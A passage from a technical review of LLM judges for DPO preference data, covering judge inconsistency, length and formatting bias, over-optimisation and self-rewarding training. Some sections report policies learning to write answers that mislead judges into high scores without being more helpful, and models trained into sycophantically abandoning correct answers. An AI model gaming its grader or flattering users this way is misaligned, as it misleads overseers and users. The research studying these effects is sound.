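With GPT-5.4-mini, the quarter of pairs closest in quality accounts for over 40% of the discarded pairs, and the quarter furthest apart for about 5%. Discarding close pairs doesn't necessarily hurt DPO, because the policy tends to learn more from pairs with a larger quality gap. But the policy then rarely learns to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

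On-policy data will usually lose more pairs to judge inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on sets of six answers, drawn either from models of very different ability or from a single model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the single-model sets, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of those difficult cases.

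Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs hardly matter, since they barely affect a ranking of all the texts. A judge that decides clear pairs well and uses length to break near-ties can still rank texts accurately. The same judge is more worrying for DPO, because many near-ties decided by length can teach the policy to write longer answers. The two-order filter won't remove these labels, because a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders.

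### Averages, ties, scores and panels

A developer can average the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, instead of discarding inconsistent pairs. This also takes twice as many calls as judging one order. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of typed decision models, averaging removed position bias by construction and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points. The developer can use the average as a soft label or round it to a choice, but rounding turns a probability of 0.51 into a full preference.

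*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes another rule, which picks a winner at random when the judge's verdicts differ between the two orders. This lets a tournament continue, but in a DPO dataset it would add labels that carry no information about which response is better.

Allowing ties lets the judge avoid guessing when neither response seems better. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judge assess each criterion before giving its verdict. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between verdicts for the two response orders by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. However, the judge writes more text per call, and ordinary DPO training leaves out pairs judged "Equal".

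Scoring each answer separately eliminates position bias, but the scores often contradict the same judge's comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that the two methods agreed only 46% to 61% of the time for eight existing models, and 66% for their own trained judge. Yagubyan's two judges scored competing answers an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners when comparing them. A judge comparing two answers may detect a difference too small for the scale to capture, or may prefer one answer when there is no real difference.

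Written criteria make judges somewhat more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own criteria for each question, changes of preference after the answers were swapped fell by 16%. Panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15%, while longer reasoning brought only a minor gain. A panel multiplies the cost by its size, and its members may share the same mistakes, as the Indian-language results show. Repeated votes from one judge average out random errors but also leave its biases in place.

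### 307 pairs out of 382

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, by Dongwu Qian, shows how these choices combine in a real DPO dataset. Qian wanted a small Chinese model to sound less like a machine, with fewer stock phrases and repetitions. He built the data as follows:

1. The policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts for short essays.
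2. He paired answers to the same prompt whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters, which left 382 pairs.
3. Two separate runs of one judge model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled each pair in opposite orders.
4. The runs agreed on 307 pairs, or 80%. Of these, 240 became training data and 67 were set aside for testing.

The judge first took a qualifying test of 16 pairs with known answers and got all of them right. In similar tests in the study, a judge had to tell human writing from a model's, which is much easier than comparing two answers from the same small model. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the 382 pairs.

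Agreement between the two runs doesn't guarantee a real preference either. The 80% figure fits two explanations for the 75 inconsistent pairs. If they came from guessing, about 75 other guesses would have matched by luck, and roughly a quarter of the 307 labels would be random. If they came from a bias towards one position, few of the 307 labels would be guesses.

The chosen answer was the shorter one in 68% of the surviving pairs. Qian attributes this to the judge's preference for shorter answers, though some longer answers may have lost because they were repetitive, the fault that appeared most often in the judges' output. In either case, the filter kept these pairs because the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

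After training on the first 89 pairs, the policy won 18 of 24 test comparisons with its earlier version, lost 2 and tied 4. This is encouraging, but the test was very small, with only eight prompts, and the same judge model graded it. When Qian trained on all 240 pairs, the policy's answers shrank to a median of 75 characters, although the prompts asked for about 300.

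## Whether the trained model takes on the judge's biases

Qian's policy may have learned to give such short answers from the judge's preference. But DPO can turn a small difference between chosen and rejected answers into a large change in the policy, so the judge's preference may explain only part of the sharp drop in length.

### Length

Shinoda and colleagues had nine labellers choose among the same answers, which isolates the labeller's influence. The table gives the average length, in characters, of AlpacaEval 2 answers from the policies trained on some of those labellers' choices.

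| Labeller | Llama policy | Gemma policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| GRM, 2B | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| … with length penalty | 1,571 | 1,400 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| … with length penalty | 1,881 | 1,611 |
| INF, 70B | 2,201 | 1,919 |

DPO on labels from the three unmodified reward models made answers 11% to 28% longer. With a length penalty on the scores, answers became shorter than before DPO in three of four cases. The trained model's answers therefore get longer or shorter depending on which the labels favor.

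A judge's length bias on a benchmark is a poor predictor of how much its labels lengthen the trained model's answers. On RewardBench, FsfairX was 17 points more accurate when the better answer was the longer one, while the difference for INF was one point. Yet their labels lengthened the Gemma policy's answers almost equally. Across all nine labellers, the benchmark measure correlates at about 0.5 with answer length for each policy, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. INF may be more biased on close, on-policy pairs than on RewardBench, or the longer answers may have been better.

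Training can also lengthen a model's answers when people, rather than an LLM judge, label the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human-labelled dialogues. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model's answers were about twice as long. Lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that, after training on the human-labelled MultiPref data, answers grew by 96 tokens for a model with half a billion parameters and by 68 for one with 8 billion.

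Longer answers account for some of DPO's success on chat benchmarks. According to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. When the opponent's answers were of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, roughly a sixth to a third smaller.

### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues add a length term to the DPO margin:

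$$\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1.0 instead of zero, which reduces the strength of its update from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the strength rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the correction kept answers much closer to their length before DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO policies that wrote equally long answers, the corrected policies had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

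The correction can go too far. On MultiPref, it removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but *BA-DPO* found that the policy then favoured the shorter answer when ranking held-out pairs. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), the same correction made Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers about 10% shorter than before DPO.

Another method, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how the loss counts an answer's tokens. The paper reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better benchmark results. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) keeps the loss unchanged and corrects the labels, using a reward model trained so that its scores depend less on length. Training on the resulting labels gave a higher win rate and better length control than either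 ordinary DPO or a length-controlled version of the loss.

Balancing the data was less effective for Qian. He trained on 90 pairs whose answers differed by at most 30 characters, but the policy's median answer length still fell from 237 characters to 121. The judge preferred a conversational style, which he thinks tends to be brief. Adding an SFT term, which rewards the policy for reproducing the chosen answers, worked better. When he trained on all 240 pairs with a small weight on this term, the median was 156 characters, compared with 75 without it, and the policy won 77% of comparisons with its earlier version, counting ties as half. A larger weight raised the median to 173 but removed the improvement in style.

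Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show this in online reinforcement learning. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a length penalty, which shortened its answers as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred without the penalty. They did not run this experiment with DPO, but they reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift.

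### Formatting

A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from very few examples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with about 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs and removed answers containing the format they were studying. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, always labelling the formatted one as chosen. When pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the data, roughly 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of pairs with lists raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

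Similarly biased reward models labeled answers from Llama 3 8B for DPO. Every resulting policy used more bold text and lists than the model had before DPO, and the amount depended on which bias the reward model had learned. Even training on labels from the reward model without any added pairs increased both.

The small share of biased pairs was in the reward model's training data, though. Once the reward model had learned to score bold text higher, it could favor the bold answer in any DPO pair where only one answer used bold. The experiment therefore shows how a small share of biased training pairs can make a judge's labels heavily biased, but it doesn't show that biased labels on 0.7% of DPO pairs would be enough to bias the trained model.

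Repeated rounds of DPO, with new answers and labels each time, increased formatting further. After the first round, on 20,000 pairs, the policy used about as much formatting as it did after ordinary DPO on 60,000 pairs, and it used more after later rounds.

### Style and substance

If policies learn style so easily, higher scores from LLM judges may not mean better answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* by combining 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety, which together contain 152,380 items with reference answers. They took three Llama 3 8B models, each fine-tuned with SFT on a different dataset, and trained them with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows the score changes, in points.

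| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's scores rose in every case, while knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety barely changed in two models but clearly improved in the third, so the judge's scores had some connection to real improvement.

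Feuer and colleagues attribute the pattern to what judges reward. When a judge rated five qualities and gave an overall verdict, its style ratings correlated at 0.999 with its verdicts, though a judge that gives both together may make them agree. Rewriting a model's answers sarcastically reduced its score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer reduced it by only 13%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because sarcasm affects the whole answer and a false fact may affect only one sentence. Versions of GPT-4 both labelled UltraFeedback and judged Arena-Hard, so a model closely related to the labeller also graded the policies.

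Newer results show that DPO can improve much more than style. Ettinger and colleagues report that DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 42.2 to 69.7. The model's score rose from 74.4 to 86.6 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, from 41.3 to 47.9 on the graduate-level science test GPQA, and by about three points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, and its IFEval score was almost unchanged.

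About half of the pairs in that dataset involved no judge. But in an earlier experiment, judged pairs alone had raised the 7B model's benchmark average by 5.5 points, so judge labels can carry substance too. Feuer and colleagues' result may therefore reflect UltraFeedback's older answers as much as it reflects judges.

### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's DPO stage also made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning it gave up correct answers more often to agree with a user. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook said otherwise. The table shows how often the 7B model switched to a wrong answer.

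| Training | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| … followed by reinforcement learning (final model) | 33.0% |
| DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1% |
| DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 38.1% |
| … with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The pairs labelled by model size raised the rate much more than the judged pairs did, although they contained almost no visible sycophancy. Only 4% of the full dataset consisted of multi-turn conversations. A user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer. Another model, Sonnet 5, classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

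Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to the models that wrote the answers. Under the same challenges, Qwen3 32B switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. If the 32B model writes every chosen answer and the 0.6B model every rejected one, the policy can fit the labels by learning which model was more likely to have written a given text. It then becomes more like the 32B model and less like the 0.6B model in general, including in how it reacts to a challenge. On this account, this can happen even if each answer contains only a faint trace of the model that wrote it.

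Several controls support this account. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the policy's switching rate. The OLMo 2 models help separate the effect of switching from that of model size, because the 7B model switched more often than the 32B model, whereas larger models generally switched more often in the Qwen3 and Llama families. Preferring the 7B model's answers raised the policy's switching rate to 17.9%, while preferring the 32B model's answers left it at 11.9%.

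The signal also seems to be spread throughout the data. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked most closely to sycophancy didn't lower the rate. Under Olmo 3's settings, training on 25,000 pairs selected to increase sycophancy had no more effect than training on 25,000 random pairs. With random subsets of the size-rule pairs, the rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs and 31.1% after 75,000. In contrast, the reward model that learned to prefer bold text needed only about 500 examples.

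Tülu 3 is a second test case. Training on its original DPO data, all selected by a judge, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

DPO made both models more likely to abandon an answer when the user called it wrong, but not clearly more likely to accept an alternative the user suggested. When the user named a specific wrong option, Olmo 3 switched 97.5% of the time even before DPO, so its rate could hardly rise. Tülu 3's rate on these prompts fell from 71.4% to 59.7% after training on the Qwen3 pairs.

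### Judge, generators or DPO

A trait in the policy can come from the judge's bias, from the habits of the models that wrote the answers, or from DPO exaggerating a small difference. To test for the judge's influence, a developer has to change the labeller while keeping the pool of answers the same. The experiments on length and formatting did this. But the sycophancy study's judged pairs and size-rule pairs contained different answers, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 favours sycophantic answers. Blank and colleagues suggest that the judge mostly chose answers from more capable models, which also tend to be more sycophantic.

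Testing for the generators' habits instead requires changing the answers while keeping the labelling rule the same, as in the 15 pairs of models. Curci and colleagues found that generators differed greatly in their length habits. Always preferring the larger model's answer selected the longer one in 87% of Gemma 2 pairs but only 44% to 48% of OLMo 2 pairs.

A policy exaggerates a bias when it changes by much more than the answers in the pairs differ. The clearest case is Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, where the number of headings jumped only if the chosen answer had more of them than the rejected one. SFT can overshoot too, since training the same model on answers with nine headings led it to write 24.6.

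In Qian's experiment, the policy wrote all the answers, so differences between generators can't explain why the answers got shorter. To separate the remaining causes, he could train on the same 240 pairs with random labels, which would show whether DPO shortens answers even when the labels carry no preference. Training on labels from a second judge with no preference for short answers would show how much of the drop in length came from the first judge's bias and how much from the long answers being repetitive.

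## What happens when a model is trained harder against its judge

A judge's bias may do little harm early in training and a great deal later. At first the policy mostly learns things the judge is right about, such as answering the question that was asked, and its answers improve. Once it has learned most of these, the remaining ways to score higher depend more on the judge's mistakes. The judge's score then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers peaks and falls, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

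### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in online reinforcement learning. Tracking true quality during training would have taken an enormous number of human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Then they trained a policy against each small model with PPO and compared the small model's score with the gold score throughout training.

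They plotted both scores against the policy's distance from its starting point:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}, \qquad \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity in the brackets is the log-ratio $h(y)$ from the DPO loss, averaged over the answers the policy now writes. A divergence of 20 means the policy, on average, gives its own answers a log-probability 20 higher than the starting model does.

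The gold score starts at zero by definition and follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. (For best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, the curve is $d\,(a - b\,d)$.) The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same. Suppose $a = 1$ for two judges, with $b = 0.4$ for the weaker one and $b = 0.3$ for the stronger one. Their policies have similar gold scores at $d = 2$ (1.45 and 1.58) but very different ones at $d = 10$ (0.79 and 3.09). A better judge therefore helps more the harder the policy trains against it. If something similar holds for DPO, it may partly explain why Lambert and colleagues' five judges produced such similar policies after one pass over the data.

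The usual safeguard is to penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. This penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point, and its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone can't explain the decline. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with higher scores always raises expected quality, though by less than it raises the score. When the noise varies as much as quality does, expected quality rises half as much as the score. For quality to fall, the errors must depend on the answer. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops improving answers.

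More labels postpone the decline, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a related way of reweighting answers, but not DPO. Their label noise was also random. A judge with systematic errors could lower the limit on useful divergence, and more labels from that judge would not raise it.

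### The same curve in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is subject to overoptimization even though it has no separate reward model whose score could rise during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using human preference data. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC, whose loss stops widening a pair's margin once that margin reaches a fixed value. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, since a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. Their gold measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

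With all three methods, win rates rose with distance and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these curves well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. When $\beta$ was low, most policies performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO.

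In DPO, the cause is that the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. A DPO policy can't search for answers that the labeller overrates, as a policy can in reinforcement learning, because its new answers are never labelled. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one label that ranks the first above the second and another that ranks the second above the first. The loss is lowest when the policy treats these two answers equally. It can do that by giving each a probability of 50%, or by giving almost all the probability to the third answer, which has no label. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability towards text of unknown quality.

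Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among policies of the same size, those that ranked held-out pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better summaries. This is a reason for caution about Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment, in which better labels improved this ranking accuracy.

Stopping training early or raising $\beta$ limits the damage from over-optimisation. Park and colleagues' length correction did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only feature the policies exaggerated. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reweighting the training examples reduces over-optimisation, especially when $\beta$ is low.

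### Judges that agree with the gold judge but train very different policies

Gao and colleagues' small reward models differed in size and accuracy. A newer study shows that judges with nearly the same accuracy can also lead to opposite results in online reinforcement learning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set up their experiment as follows:

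1. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length about answers from Tülu 3's preference data and scored each from 0 to 9.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce these scores. The *non-reasoning judges* learned to state a score immediately. The *reasoning judges*, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score, and then trained with GRPO to bring their scores closer to the gold ones.
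3. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three policies with GRPO: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, all already finished chat models. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts at different points in training.

The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha and scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The last column describes how the gold judge scored the policies trained against each judge.

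| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| … with written criteria from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitating medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, and lower on average |
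| Reasoning, 8B, imitating very short reasoning | 79.9 | Declined more severely |

Nearly every policy eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. But the gold judge's scores collapsed for every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge. A larger non-reasoning judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold-judge score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the collapse.

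Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain which policies collapsed. The 14B non-reasoning judge had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge, but the policies trained against it still failed. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge scored highly.

Liu and colleagues read over 100 answers from a Llama policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy had learned to write answers that misled judges into giving high scores, without becoming more helpful. Its high scores are therefore not good evidence that reasoning judges train better policies. The gold scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which fits the discovery of such a strategy. The gold judge's instructions already included safeguards, because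 similar answers had appeared in a trial run, and further changes to the instructions did not help.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same 8B policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult prompts. Another Llama policy, trained by a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, again by misleading the grader.

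Both kinds of judge therefore led to over-optimisation. The policies trained by non-reasoning judges exploited flaws that the gold judge didn't share, so their gold scores fell, while those trained by the successful reasoning judges found flaws that it did share. Liu and colleagues emphasise that access to the gold judge's reasoning was important. Judges trained to imitate this reasoning probably also picked up its weaknesses, which would explain the shared flaws, but the experiments don't test this directly. Without human grading, they also can't show whether any of the reasoning judges would have trained a more helpful policy if training had stopped earlier.

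Other work on online reinforcement learning tries to correct this problem during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. The researchers then had a language model periodically read the policy's recent answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. The penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes part of the reward from fixed rules, so a policy can't raise that part by exploiting an LLM judge's biases.

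### One round of DPO, and then another

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies wrote more than a million answers over 1,200 training steps, and the judges scored them. Whenever an unusual answer scored well, the next update made similar answers more likely, so a policy could develop a strategy that was rare in its original answers.

A single round of DPO breaks this cycle because the judge labels all the pairs before training starts. Suppose a kind of answer that misleads the judge appears once in a million samples. A developer who samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts will probably get none, and DPO can't reinforce a pattern that is missing from its pairs. DPO can still exaggerate common features, such as length, and drift towards answers the judge hasn't scored, but the judge's scores don't guide that drift towards the judge's weak points.

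In *iterative DPO*, the policy writes new answers after each round, a judge labels them, and DPO runs again. This brings back part of the cycle. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of answers, and the judge always ranks answers with that habit first. With eight answers per prompt, about 8% of prompts have at least one answer with the habit. If the first round raises the habit's frequency to 10%, that share rises to 57% in the second round, and the habit then distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one in much of the data.

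Answers often get longer in this way. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an experiment in which iterative DPO with a reward model improved answers but also made them longer. With a length penalty, the policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% on AlpacaEval 2. In experiments by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, formatting also increased over repeated rounds.

New labels can also reduce over-optimisation, provided they come from a better source than the judge. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds and retraining the reward model on new gold labels in each round adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score. In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, four rounds would raise the score at $d = 4.5$ from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together.

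Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea over four rounds of PPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the policy's latest answers. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its SFT version each round was safer than continuing from the latest one, because policies that had over-optimised badly rarely recovered.

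Iterative DPO with an unchanged judge provides only part of this benefit. Training on the judge's new labels for the policy's latest answers corrects some of the drift towards unjudged text, but these labels contain no new information about where the judge is wrong. Iterative DPO also usually continues from the latest policy, which was the riskier choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

Results often level off or fall after two or three rounds of training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama 3 8B policy trained with an LLM judge's labels had length-controlled win rates of 20.3%, 21.8% and 16.9% after successive rounds. The same prompts appeared in every round, which may have contributed to the drop. But a decline doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting a judge. *ImProver 2* (2026) uses repeated preference optimisation to improve mathematical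 proofs, with targets such as proof length, which can be measured without a judge. Its results also peaked in the second or third round, apparently because the model had already learned the most common improvements.

### When the policy is its own judge

A fixed judge may become too weak as the policy improves. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed using the policy itself as the judge, so both could improve together. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each DPO round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and scored each three times from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the training pair.

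| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Accuracy as a judge | Answer length, relative to SFT | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 | 60.3 |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 | 59.3 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 57.7 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, which this version of the win rate doesn't correct for. The researchers' own small blind comparison also favoured the later models. Scores fell slightly on school maths and also fell on several other knowledge and reasoning tests. The three-point improvement in judging could be chance, since the test had only 541 answers. The model's biggest gain as a judge came before DPO, when examples of judging raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%.

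*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the limits of this method to its focus on improving the model's answers. Meta-rewarding therefore also trains the model's judging, using extra DPO pairs made from the model's comparisons of its own written judgments. To keep answers from getting longer, it chooses the shortest answer among those with nearly the best score and rejects the longest among those with nearly the worst. If scores run from 2.5 to 4.5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, the shortest answer scoring at least 4.3 becomes the chosen answer.

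The starting point was Llama 3 8B Instruct. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the same length rule for both methods:

| DPO round | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed about the same length, so the growth in length in Yuan and colleagues' experiment was avoidable. Meta-rewarding kept improving in the fourth round, while self-rewarding levelled off. But their win rates were less than a point apart after the third round, and each has a standard error of well over a point. Meta-rewarding also trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so its late advantage is at best a delayed effect of that training.

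According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), self-rewarding stalls because the chosen and rejected answers become more alike each round, until the DPO gradient almost vanishes. The paper proposes including answers from the original model among the candidates, which keeps the two answers in a pair further apart. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in maths by having the model judge individual steps of a solution and training it on those steps with DPO.

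*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account of a simplified case, in which the model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it already assigns to that answer. Training then makes likely answers more likely. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each round of training matches the reward difference exactly, the probabilities become 69% and 31% after one round and 84% and 16% after two. This helps when the model's initial preferences are usually right, but each round also strengthens the wrong ones. A judge that writes out a verdict may use information that these probabilities don't capture, so the result doesn't fully describe Yuan and colleagues' method.

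*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) tests whether letting the judge change is risky. Two copies of a model went through the same first round of preference optimisation, with the same deliberately corrupted labels. In later rounds, one copy judged with its updated weights, while the other used a frozen copy of the original model as its judge. The bad labels could harm both at first, but the progressive collapse that followed was much stronger in the copy that judged with its updated weights. Early mistakes had made that copy a worse judge before it labelled the data for the next round.

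*J-Zero* (2026), by contrast, reports that improvement lasts longer when the judge trains alongside the policy than when it stays frozen. But its judge is a separate reward model trained on preference pairs built for the purpose. Some pairs rely on known differences between the models that wrote the answers, and others on breaking a hard task into easier parts. The judge therefore receives information that doesn't come from its own earlier verdicts, whereas a self-rewarding model that has started to misjudge answers has no outside information to correct it.

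## How to test whether a judge's quality reaches the trained model

A policy trained on a judge's labels tends to score well with that judge whether or not its answers have improved, so a high score from the same judge doesn't show that they have. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which studies a relative of DPO, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, rated every candidate, served as one of the two AlpacaEval opponents and judged the results. The paper reports a length-controlled win rate of 70.18% against an older GPT-4, but cautions that this shows one judge's preference rather than quality in general.

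### How much a related grader inflates the score

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They distinguish three ways the model that produces the training data can be related to the grader. The two can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.

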